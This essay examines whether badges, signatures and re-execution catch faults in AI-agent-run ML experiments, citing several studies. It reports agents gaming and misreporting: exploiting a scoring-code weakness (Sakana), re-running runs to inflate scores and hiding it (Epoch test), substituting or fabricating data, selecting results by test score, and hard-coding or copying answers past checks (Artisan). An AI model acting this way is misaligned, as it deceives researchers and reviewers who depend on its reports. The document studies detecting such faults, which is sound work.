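These penalties mainly affect the laboratory and the company. The director's personal risk varies by country because the OECD leaves legal liability to national law. According to *Report Statements*, a guide from the Research Quality Association, the director's signed statement of compliance is a legal document in countries that have made GLP part of their law.

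Like artifact evaluation, GLP keeps some bad news from outsiders. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979) explains that the agency's investigators do not routinely see the results of a laboratory's own quality assurance inspections. The OECD lets government inspectors read these reports to judge whether the quality assurance unit is doing its job, but not as an easy way to find the laboratory's faults. These limits are probably meant to let staff write more frankly about their colleagues.

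GLP also settles who must deal with an error found later. The study director signs an amendment giving the reason for the correction, and the quality assurance unit inspects it. If the director has left, the laboratory appoints a new one, who signs instead. A badge creates no such duty. Authors remain answerable to their publisher and colleagues, as they would be without a badge, but the student who built the artifact may have graduated, and nobody has to take over.

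### Is a badge the lighter check?

A badge system is much easier to set up than GLP. It needs no law, regulator or permanent quality assurance department, and a conference can start one with a website and a call for volunteers. Authors can't add a badge to their paper themselves. At POPL, for example, the publisher adds it.

The Results Reproduced badge also tests the output. If a reviewer runs the code and gets 71% where the paper reports 80%, the discrepancy needs explaining, whoever was in charge and however good the records are. This is especially helpful when an agent did the work, because the reviewer can find the discrepancy without first deciding who was responsible.

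Applying GLP to every agent-run machine learning experiment would also be stricter than the FDA is with drug companies. The FDA excludes basic exploratory studies from GLP, such as early experiments to see whether a substance might be useful at all. Most papers that propose a new training method are closer to that kind of work than to a safety study. The comparison fits better when a developer runs a safety test and a regulator relies on the result.

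However, badges impose a light burden partly because they require so little. OOPSLA (2024) gave the Available badge without any evaluation. Committees also usually start work after a paper is accepted, so finding a wrong number may have little effect on whether the conference publishes the paper.

Conferences could evaluate artifacts before deciding whether to accept a paper. ETAPS committees already do this for some papers, as well as evaluating artifacts for accepted ones. But if a failed re-run could get a paper rejected, authors would want a right of appeal, and reviewers would need more time and training. A compulsory system with penalties would lose much of the simplicity that makes badges attractive.

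Signing off on any single experiment also takes seconds, while re-running it can take reviewers days of work. In its guidelines for MICRO, a computer architecture conference, cTuning (2023) warns that re-running complex experiments, such as training a deep learning model, can take weeks or months, so some artifacts may be unable to earn the Reproduced badge.

Most of the cost of GLP comes from the inspections, archives and trained staff that give a signature its value. A conference could add a signature line to its submission form for almost nothing, but without the rest of the system, the line would provide little assurance beyond what the authors' names on the front page already give.

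### What is a signature worth if the signer did not watch?

Study directors had to vouch for work they hadn't fully observed long before AI agents ran experiments. The OECD's *The Role and Responsibilities of the Study Director in GLP Studies* (1999) says that, in theory, directors could only fulfil their responsibility by being present for the whole study. Since that is not always feasible, they review the procedures and data during the study and record what kind of reviews they did and how often. Staff tell them about departures from the protocol. The OECD advises directors to sign the final report only if they are satisfied that it is complete, true and accurate.

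One person can supervise only a limited number of studies in this way, so FDA inspectors use the master schedule to check whether management is controlling each director's workload. A laboratory that had one scientist sign for hundreds of agent-run experiments a month would have trouble passing that check.

A director's signature can thus provide some assurance even if the director did not see most of the work, because trained people did that work and signed for their own parts. An agent replaces many of those people. It cannot lose its job or reputation for entering a false number, and it may work faster than anyone can follow. When data goes directly into a computer, the FDA requires the laboratory to identify the individual responsible for the input. In an agent-run experiment, that would probably be the person who started the agent, who may not have seen the numbers until they appeared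 in the results table.

GLP also has rules for software, but they were written for programs that stay the same from one study to the next. The director must ensure that the computer systems in a study have been validated, or tested to show that they suit their purpose. The OECD expects a laboratory to carry out a full validation when it modifies one of the outside programs that support the OECD's test guidelines. An agent may write new code for every experiment, so validating the agent once would not cover the code it writes later. The laboratory could validate each new script, but that would take much of the time the agent saved.

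Spot checks would help only a little. Suppose an agent takes 3,000 steps, and in one of them it accidentally lets test data into the training set. If the signer reads 100 steps at random, they have about a 3% chance of reading the faulty one. Even if 30 of the steps were faulty, the signer would miss all of them about 36% of the time. These figures assume that the signer recognises a faulty step whenever they read one. Reading all the steps at a minute each would take 50 hours.

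A signer could do better by choosing what to read. The code that splits the data, the code that computes the score and the step that fills in the results table are more likely to matter than the agent's repeated attempts to install a library. The signature would also be more useful if the signer had to list these checks, much as the FDA requires an electronic signature to show its meaning. A signer can accept general responsibility without having read anything, but one who confirmed that they had compared the results table with the logs could be held to that.

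Even that general acceptance of responsibility gives a conference or regulator somebody to sanction, so the signer has a reason to supervise the agent more closely. But the threat of sanctions only works if someone finds the errors. The FDA has inspectors who can demand the records and compare them with the report, whereas machine learning conferences do not. A re-run would be one of the few ways for a conference to discover that a signer was wrong, and the signer would then have to explain the difference or correct the paper.

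## Which faults in agent-run experiments does re-execution catch?

Re-execution catches faults that make the published numbers differ from what the code produces. It exposes invented numbers, code that does not run and results that appear on only one machine. It usually repeats mistakes in the experiment itself, such as test data in the training set or a faulty scoring script. It also cannot show what the agent ran but left out of the paper.

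The table sorts common faults by what happens when a reviewer runs the submitted code again and compares the output with the paper.

| Fault | Effect of a re-run | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A number that no run produced | Usually exposes it | Comparing the paper with the logs |
| Code that does not run | Exposes it | Nothing else is needed |
| A result that depends on one machine | Exposes it if the reviewer uses a different machine | Records of the hardware and software |
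| A real number from the wrong experiment | Exposes it if the reviewer checks each number against its own experiment | Tracing the number to its run |
| Test data in the training set | Repeats it | Reading the code that splits the data |
| A misleading metric | Repeats it | Comparing the metric with the goal of the study |
| A weak baseline | Repeats it | Running a stronger baseline |
| A faulty evaluation script | Repeats it | Scoring the output with separate code |
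| The luckiest of many runs | Repeats it with the same seed | Several runs with fresh seeds |
| Runs left out of the paper | Cannot show them | A full log, or a plan fixed in advance |

A re-run can miss even the faults near the top if the script only prints stored numbers or the reviewers work on the authors' computer.

A weak baseline is harder to spot because nothing in the package is false. Suppose an agent tunes its new method carefully but runs the older method with default settings. A re-run will confirm both scores, but the gap between them is weak evidence of which method is better.

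### How often do agents misstate their results?

Reported rates of misstatement range from 5% to more than 80%, depending on the agent and on what counts as a misstatement. One of the early figures comes from MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 201 research tasks drawn from machine learning workshops. MLR-Bench found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected, according to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026). The agents tested in MLR-Bench are now well out of date.

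In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents each write 39 computer science papers. Two of the researchers then compared every paper with its code and output files.

| Agent | Paper did not match the code or output | Too little experimental evidence | Experiments differed from the plan or the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 41% | 21% |
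| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 82% | 33% |

The mismatches in the first column include wrong numbers and wrong descriptions of the experiment. A re-run would expose a wrong number. But if a paper reports the code's output correctly and describes a component that the code doesn't contain, the re-run will still match the reported numbers.

Newer agents still fail often. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in fields from quantum computing to scientific machine learning. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude-Opus-5.5 on four. The other six agents passed on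 none.

The 84% failure rate depends heavily on the judge, GPT-6-Astra, which is also the model behind the most successful agent. A submission failed if it missed any item on the integrity list. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another company's model re-grade 30 of the submissions. It ranked the agents' makers in the same order, which is some reassurance about favouritism, but it passed twice as many submissions.

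Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand. They found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but the agent had taken them from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The judge's checks almost never detected overt cheating, such as numbers written directly into the code.

A reviewer should compare each reported number with the re-run of the specific experiment it is attributed to. Suppose a paper reports 84.2% accuracy on dataset A, but the agent got that score on dataset B and scored 79.0% on A. Re-running the experiment on A will expose the error, but a reviewer who runs everything and looks for 84.2 anywhere in the output will find it and may accept the claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried an automated version of this shortcut, checking only whether a number appeared in the agent's files, and it accepted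 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

They also wrote a program that checks whether the text around a number identifies the right source. Human labellers agreed that 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and people could trace most of the rest, so a number it doesn't certify is not necessarily wrong.

Re-execution can miss an error in the agent's script because the re-run repeats it. If the code that fills in the results table takes dataset A's score from dataset B's file, running it again will produce the same wrong table. To catch the error, the reviewer has to check the table against the output of each experiment.

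### What if the scoring code is wrong?

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to rewrite machine learning code as faster programs for GPUs. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times in its own tests. Outsiders who analysed the system could not verify these speed-ups, according to the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a weakness in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, so a program could be fast because it skipped part of its job.

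If a reviewer had only repeated Sakana's evaluation, the same weakness would probably have produced the same speed-ups. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that one Twitter user examined some of the generated programs. The case therefore supports publishing an agent's code, and suggests that a reviewer should also test the output with a check that the agent could not access while working.

Scoring code can also fail without any agent exploiting it. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two public leaderboards that compare AI agents. On one customer-service benchmark, a general-purpose agent trailed a purpose-built one by 13 points on tasks involving the airline's database. The general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that did not trigger the grader, so the software scored only about half of that agent's attempts and recorded the rest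 as failures. When Liu graded the unscored attempts under the benchmark's own rule, the overall gap closed.

Liu found the error in the published files without re-running any agent. A re-run with the same grader would have been expensive and would probably have repeated the gap, because the agent would have kept ending its conversations the same way. In another of Liu's cases, a check misread four files while re-grading old attempts, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points with no error message.

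In these experiments people tested agents, but an agent that runs its own experiments relies on the same kinds of software. Liu suggests reporting the share of attempts that the software graded. A reviewer who saw that the share was about half would know something was wrong before running anything.

### The best of 20 runs

A result can also mislead when every score is correct. Suppose an agent tries 20 configurations of a training method, and all of them have the same true accuracy as the baseline, 80.0%. Scores still vary between runs because of chance, such as the order in which the model sees the data. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations, or about 0.93 points, above the mean. The agent then reports its highest score, about 80.93%, as an improvement over the baseline, although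 no configuration is better than any other.

Rerunning the winning configuration with the same seed on a deterministic setup gives 80.93% again. With a fresh seed, the expected score is 80.0%, so on average the gain disappears. But the reviewer may still award the badge, because under the 5% tolerance at PETS, any score from about 76.9% to 85.0% counts as a match for 80.93%.

Comparing the method with the baseline is a better test, but one fresh run of each is not enough. Since the two are equally good, the new method will come out ahead about half the time. With five fresh runs of each, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be about 0.32 points. That would usually be small enough to distinguish a true gain of 0.93 points from zero, while a gain that came from picking the best run would usually be indistinguishable from zero.

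Fresh seeds help only when a high score came from luck in training. A configuration may also score well because it happens to suit the examples in the test set, and it will keep that advantage in every rerun until it is tested on new data.

The reviewer also doesn't learn about the other 19 configurations from the re-run. If the paper disclosed them, a reader could work out that chance alone would produce an expected gain of about 0.93 points. Agents make the problem worse because they can try more configurations with little effort. With 100 equally good configurations, the expected gain from picking the best would be about 1.25 points.

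Two models did something very similar in a test that the research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new training technique. It compared their results with a technique that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes.

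Both models struggled, and both re-ran nearly identical training runs to get better scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol did not mention its repeats at all. Owen and Bye say the transcripts show that both models recognised this would falsely inflate their scores.

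Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That fell to 15% when Epoch excluded improvements that went outside the task's scope and accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as new. Re-running the chosen checkpoints would have confirmed their scores, but only the transcripts showed how the models had chosen them.

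### Four faults in two AI scientist systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) is the most detailed controlled study of such faults. It tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can turn a research task into a finished paper, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data into training, reporting only flattering metrics, and using test scores to decide which experiment to report.

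Because the language models in these systems might have memorised existing datasets, Luo and colleagues invented a task. The system receives sequences of coloured shapes and has to train a model to accept or reject each one according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

To test benchmark choice, they gave each system a list of 20 versions of the task, in random order and under meaningless names, and asked it to pick four. In some runs they also showed the best previous score for each version, which was higher for easier versions. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy versions when it could see the previous scores: 47% of its choices then came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't see them.

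To test for data leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method without leakage could score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would mean the system had seen the test labels or changed the test. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 trained on the test data in 20 runs each. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or data it had made up, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory also changed the data in two runs and disclosed neither change.

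A re-run of that code would return 100% again. To find the fault, a reviewer would have to notice that the script loads or creates a different dataset from the one in the paper.

To test whether the systems would report only the more favourable metric, Luo and colleagues gave them two equally valid accuracy scores, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They then added errors to the test labels that lowered one score more than the other. They found no sign that either system chose a score because it was higher. Agent Laboratory was influenced by the order of the instructions. When the shape score came first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither score in 16 of 40 runs and used its own measures instead.

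The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which result to report. Researchers should use validation data to choose between models and keep the test data for a single final measurement. To test whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. At first, the candidate with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. Then they reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

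| Candidate the system chose, in 200 trials | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Same candidate, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Same candidate, test scores reversed | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems changed their choices, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores about half the time. This is the best-of-20 problem, with the software making the selection routinely. Users of such a system could submit an inflated result without knowing that it had been selected, and rerunning the code for the chosen experiment would still reproduce that result.

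### Does it help to read the logs and code?

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults without running anything. For each fault, it examined 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs of every experiment.

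| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. Adding logs and code raised its F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that were right. The improvement was largest for data leakage, which an auditor can see in the code that splits the data. The auditor also caught 67% of projects with selection by test score, up from 32%, because the logs contained the runs the paper left out.

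A re-run would mostly repeat these faults, so reading and re-running are complementary. But the auditor also raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects. Half the projects in the experiment were faulty, which made the alarms look more reliable than they might be in practice. If only one paper in ten had a given fault, auditing 1,000 papers would produce about 78 correct alarms and 270 false ones, all of which somebody would have to investigate.

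The experiment may also have been easier than a real audit. Some faults were rare in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand. For data leakage, they changed the code to put the test set into the training set and edited the logs to match. A real agent might not log its fault so accurately. An auditor also can't find discarded runs that somebody has deleted from the log, which is one argument for tamper-evident logs. An ordinary artifact would be even less useful, since authors usually package only the experiments in the paper.

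Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers rate papers higher when they can't see the code and logs. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as its estimated average for human submissions to ICLR 2025. AI reviewers that could also inspect the code and logs gave an average 0.85 points lower. These reviewers used different models and instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

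Newer auditors may be much better than the one from 2025. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best AI verifiers found about 30% of the errors in policy-evaluation papers in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026. The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error each and doesn't account for false alarms. Machine learning experiments may also be harder to check than policy evaluations.

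### When the numbers are right but the research is weak

An agent can also report its results honestly and still produce a poor paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. For each, the agent had six days, GPUs and $3,000 of model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's versions as they would a conference submission, and gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

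The researchers reviewed the code and the record of the model's calls and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make its conclusions more attractive. The agent tended to start with ambitious claims and drop them when the evidence went against them. It also wrote a single script to reproduce all its results. Five times, a subagent, to which the main agent had assigned part of the work, invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check subagents' work, and it caught all five cases before the final draft.

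This is a much better record than in Epoch AI's test, but two papers are too few to show how often agents are honest. The tasks were also different. Epoch asked for a method that beat a baseline, so a model with no good ideas could still improve its score by repeating runs. The agent in the Kirgis study could write up a negative result, and in both cases it did.

The reviewers objected mainly to the design of the experiments. The agent had relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and some of its conclusions went far beyond its evidence. In one paper, the agent looked for a way to detect when a model's input data differs from the data the model was built for. After several signals from inside the model failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewers had raised many of the same problems,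 but the agent mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Of the three agents they tested, Codex had the fewest mismatches between its papers and its files, yet 41% of its papers had too little experimental evidence, such as a single small dataset or one random seed. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their related-work sections mentioned newer ones. An artifact committee could still award every badge to a paper with these faults.

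## Can AI agents do the re-execution?

AI agents can re-run research code on a scale that no volunteer committee could match, and they have helped find errors in papers that already held badges. They are less reliable at judging whether a run supports a paper's claims. Two agents testing the same claim can reach opposite verdicts, and the tools built for artifact committees leave the final decision to a person.

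### 2,226 papers in 19 days

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers from that year's ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants published 6,816 records of reproduction attempts, called logbooks, on 2,226 accepted papers. By comparison, NeurIPS accepted 16 papers for this year's Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, though those studies had to pass journal peer review.

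| Outcome at the ICML event | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 | 11% |

The categories overlap because a paper can have both verified and falsified claims. Nearly half of the papers had no verified claim, but that doesn't mean their results were wrong. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to missing artifacts and to tests at a reduced scale.

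The agents found real faults. One paper had a flawed theorem about robustness, and another's code used a different loss function (the quantity that training minimises) from the one in its theory. In a third, padding tokens (filler that makes texts equally long) distorted the evaluation. Some counterexamples appeared only after more steps than the original experiments had run. Authors had confirmed several of the findings and begun corrections by the time Abid wrote. Rerunning the authors' scripts would probably not have revealed most of these faults. The agents found them because their task at the event was to test claims, including theoretical ones.

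SAI, a group co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, got less encouraging figures from the same conference. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that SAI examined all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation, about 0.7% of submissions, and completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers, and more than 80% in only eight. Code that would not run, missing files and broken dependencies caused many of the failures. Like the figures from the Hugging Face event, SAI's figures combine results that the re-run contradicted with results that nobody could test, so neither set is an error rate for machine learning papers.

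### How a claim earned its verdict

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide that participants gave their agents, required a separate logbook page for each major claim. A logging tool saved the exact command, scripts, output and running time. The agent also had to publish its working folder, including settings, logs and intermediate files. If the authors had released no code, the agent had to attempt the experiment from the paper alone. Such an attempt is closer to what ACM calls replication than to what an artifact committee does.

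Under the guide, the agent was to do at least one substantial run for every empirical claim where feasible. Otherwise it could do a "toy" run, with a fraction of the data, a simpler stand-in task or a much weaker model, as long as it labelled the run and explained the obstacle. Toy runs were hard to avoid with $20 of free computing credit per person. They are also hard to interpret. According to one logbook on Hugging Face, a paper's 18% accuracy figure for working out where photographs were taken "does not reproduce at reduced scale", which leaves open whether it would at full scale.

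Hugging Face's rules were looser about replacing models. If a paper relied on a commercial model that wasn't its contribution, agents could use an open model of a similar class, and the attempt still counted as full reproduction. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method works in general, but a weak test of the published numbers, because two models can score differently on the same task even if the authors reported everything correctly.

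An automated judge then read each logbook and gave every claim two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a toy reproduction and none otherwise. Because full reproductions and full falsifications earned the same score, participants had no reason to prefer confirming a paper, but they could gain points by submitting more logbooks. The runner-up on the leaderboard, who goes by ProCreations, had 352 logbooks in the final count, or more than 18 for each day of the event. One person is unlikely to have read them all closely.

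In a reply to a post by ProCreations, another user did a recount of the public records. A single language model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook. For 405 claims across 240 papers, close to Abid's count of 242, it accepted both a logbook that verified the claim and one that falsified it. ProCreations' agents falsified 267 claims, and other participants' agents earned a "verified" verdict on 142 of those claims, worded identically.

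One of the conflicts concerned a mathematical result that was supposed to hold for values up to and including two-thirds. ProCreations' agent tested 60 variants at two-thirds, and the result failed in all of them. Another participant's agent found that the result held at four smaller values. It also saw a failure at 0.66 but attributed that to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own conclusion. But they do not deserve equal weight, because one sound counterexample at two-thirds refutes the result, no matter how many other values work.

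A "verified" or "falsified" verdict therefore means that a language model found one logbook convincing. Abid reports that later review disproved some of the "falsified" verdicts. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, the organisers planned to read the winners' logbooks before awarding prizes. Most of the other logbooks received only the automated verdict.

### Can an agent re-create a results table?

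An artifact committee has an easier task than the participants in that event because it starts with the authors' code. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) presents Artisan, an agent built for this situation. Given a paper, its artifact and one table, Artisan writes a script that re-creates the table. A reviewer can then check the result by reading the script and rerunning it without the agent.

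Artisan shows the agent the table with question marks in place of the digits. When the agent submits a script, Artisan runs it in a fresh container and compares the output with the published numbers. It reports which numbers matched but not the correct values of the others. A language model then checks that the script computes the results rather than just copying them.

Baek and Pradel added these precautions because agents cheated. During development, one agent with access to the real table encoded it in its script so that the numbers would not appear as plain text. Others copied result files from the artifact or extracted the table from the PDF, and one searched for the preprint and downloaded it. When Baek and Pradel switched off the check for copying, the number of scripts that just copied the answer rose from two to 21 out of 60. In a separate test, the check wrongly accepted three of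 30 known copies.

With the GPT-5.1 model, Artisan re-created 44 of 60 tables, compared with 14 for a simpler agent using the same model. For 24 of the 44, its script did the most complete reproduction possible. For the other 20, it started from raw data the authors had saved and repeated only the analysis. Repeating the analysis can reveal a mistake in the analysis but not in the experiment that produced the data.

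The most useful result for artifact committees was that Baek and Pradel, with Artisan's help, found 20 errors in 13 of the 23 papers they studied, all of which held the Reusable badge. In nine cases the public artifact differed from the one used for the paper, in five somebody had copied a number wrongly, in four the error was in rounding, and in two the artifact itself was faulty. Many of the differences were tiny, such as 66.3 instead of 66.4, but one paper printed 1.15 where its artifact gave 0.15. Baek and Pradel reported the 16 errors that weren't about rounding, and the authors confirmed 14. A person had to decide each time whether the script, the artifact or the paper was wrong.

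These papers were unusually easy to re-run. Baek and Pradel started with 114 badged papers and dropped any that didn't use Docker, a common container system, or that needed GPUs, commercial models or more than eight hours. They also dropped nine papers in which Baek could not reproduce any table by hand. Few machine learning papers would meet these criteria. Artisan also requires an exact match, so it can't handle results that vary between runs, including, as Baek and Pradel point out, those in their own paper.

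Letting an agent keep trying until the numbers match is also risky. One artifact stored raw p-values, while the paper reported p-values adjusted for multiple tests. Artisan's first script failed the comparison, so the agent added the adjustment and passed. The repair was legitimate because the paper reports adjusted values, but a reviewer who saw only the successful script might not notice that the authors' code did not produce the published table. An agent could hide a more serious discrepancy in the same way, by finding a calculation that gives the expected answer, so the reviewer needs a list of everything the agent changed.

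### Can an agent award the badge?

*Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by grading the changes. Its rubric, ARTIFACTGUIDE, has five levels of intervention, from running the artifact exactly as documented to altering the algorithm, the metric or the way the results are generated. An artifact that needs the highest level cannot earn the Functional badge. Stored output doesn't count towards the badge either, because the reviewer has to run something and obtain a valid result related to the paper.

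To write the rubric, Wu and colleagues started from ACM's policy, interviewed 20 people with experience of artifacts, and tested a draft on 24 real ones. Two of the researchers reviewed these separately and agreed on the final badge for only 54% of them. They disagreed, for example, about whether Functional requires a full reproduction or just a representative run. After settling such questions, they reviewed the same 24 artifacts again and agreed on all of them, which is less impressive because they had already discussed the cases. But they also agreed closely when they independently reviewed 60 new artifacts (Cohen's kappa was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

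They then gave these 60 artifacts to several coding agents, all running on the same language model, and counted how often each agent chose the same badge as the researchers.

| Agent | ACM's policy alone | With the rubric | With the rubric and instructions for each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 49% | 56% | 59% |
| Cline | 34% | 53% | 59% |
| Codex | 39% | 56% | 68% |
| ARTIFACTCOPILOT (built for the task) | not tested | not tested | 71% |

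In Wu and colleagues' table, every agent tested both with and without the rubric did better with it. The abstract reports gains of 10.55 to 28.34 percentage points from the rubric, but those figures also include the effect of the instructions for each stage. The rubric alone added between 7 and 18 points.

When ARTIFACTCOPILOT rated an artifact as at least Functional, the researchers agreed about 99% of the time, but it recognised only 71% of the artifacts that deserved the badge. It gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 32 of the 60 artifacts. Most disagreements between agents and researchers arose after the software was working, when the agents had trouble judging whether an output supported a claim in the paper or whether an example showed that the code was reusable.

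Researchers assigned the reference badges using the same rubric as the agent, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured the agent. They also tested only the Available, Functional and Reusable badges. Awarding Results Reproduced would require more of the kind of judgement that agents were worst at.

Agents have also struggled to get less tidy artifacts running. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2025) tested a set of tools on the machine learning papers from Olszewski and colleagues' 2023 study of security conferences. One tool predicts from the paper and its README whether the work is reproducible, and another checks the paper's text for common flaws in study design. An agent tries to install and run the code, then passes a working container or an error log to a human reviewer. The agent set up 28% of the artifacts that people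 had managed to run, and the combined pipeline classified 72% of papers correctly.

Heye and colleagues suggest that a conference could use the prediction to drop unpromising submissions automatically. This seems unwise because authors could improve their score by writing a better README without fixing the code, and a sound experiment with poor documentation could be rejected before anyone ran it.

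### Re-running the code or rebuilding the analysis

Social scientists have tested agents on two tasks. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of social science papers, agents re-ran the original code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods, but not the analysis code, and had them rebuild the analysis. They distinguish both tasks from robustness tests, which check whether a result holds under other reasonable ways of analysing the same data.

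Rebuilding is the stronger test because the new code won't contain the old code's bugs, but a mismatch is harder to explain. Suppose researchers write that they "excluded incomplete responses". An agent might drop everyone who skipped any question, while the original team dropped only people who skipped the main one. The two analyses would use different samples and give different estimates, even though neither program had a bug. Re-running the original code avoids this ambiguity, but it also can't reveal that the description was inadequate.

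High scores for re-running code call for some caution. According to the AI company K-Dense, SocSci-Repro-Bench includes only papers whose materials were confirmed to run beforehand. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents handle working packages, and gives little evidence of how much of social science is reproducible. K-Dense contrasts it with REPRO-Bench, a 2025 benchmark on which agents rated each paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4. The best off-the-shelf agent was right 21.4% of the time, while random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Newer agents may do better.

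The largest test of re-running is in economics. *An LLM Workflow that Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied a language model to 4,452 replication packages from five journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.) A flagged discrepancy need not be a serious error. If most resemble the mismatches that Artisan found, many will come from rounding or outdated files. But someone still has to sort through 3,460 articles to find the serious errors, so automating the re-run moves much of the work to a later stage.

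Until recently, most agents could not replicate a machine learning paper from scratch. PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on replicating 20 ICML papers, with the work divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best agent at the time scored 21%, below human researchers. A year later, participants in the ICML event were using agents to try to replicate hundreds of papers.

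*Replicating ML Papers with Agents* tests whether agents replicate papers consistently, using 12 runs on four scientific machine learning papers. The agent had to turn each claim into a target and save evidence for it, and the software didn't mark the job as finished until the evidence was in place. All 12 runs passed, and the agents matched all 158 targets. But the runs differed in how they divided the same paper into targets and in how close their numbers came to the published ones.

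A perfect score is less informative when the agent writes its own list of targets. In one run, the agent might turn a table of ten numbers into ten targets, while in another it might set a single target, such as "the new method beats the baseline". Both runs could score 100%, although the second would test much less. A conference could avoid this by fixing the claims and tolerances before any agent starts, which would also make the runs comparable.

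### What do agents find by reading the code?

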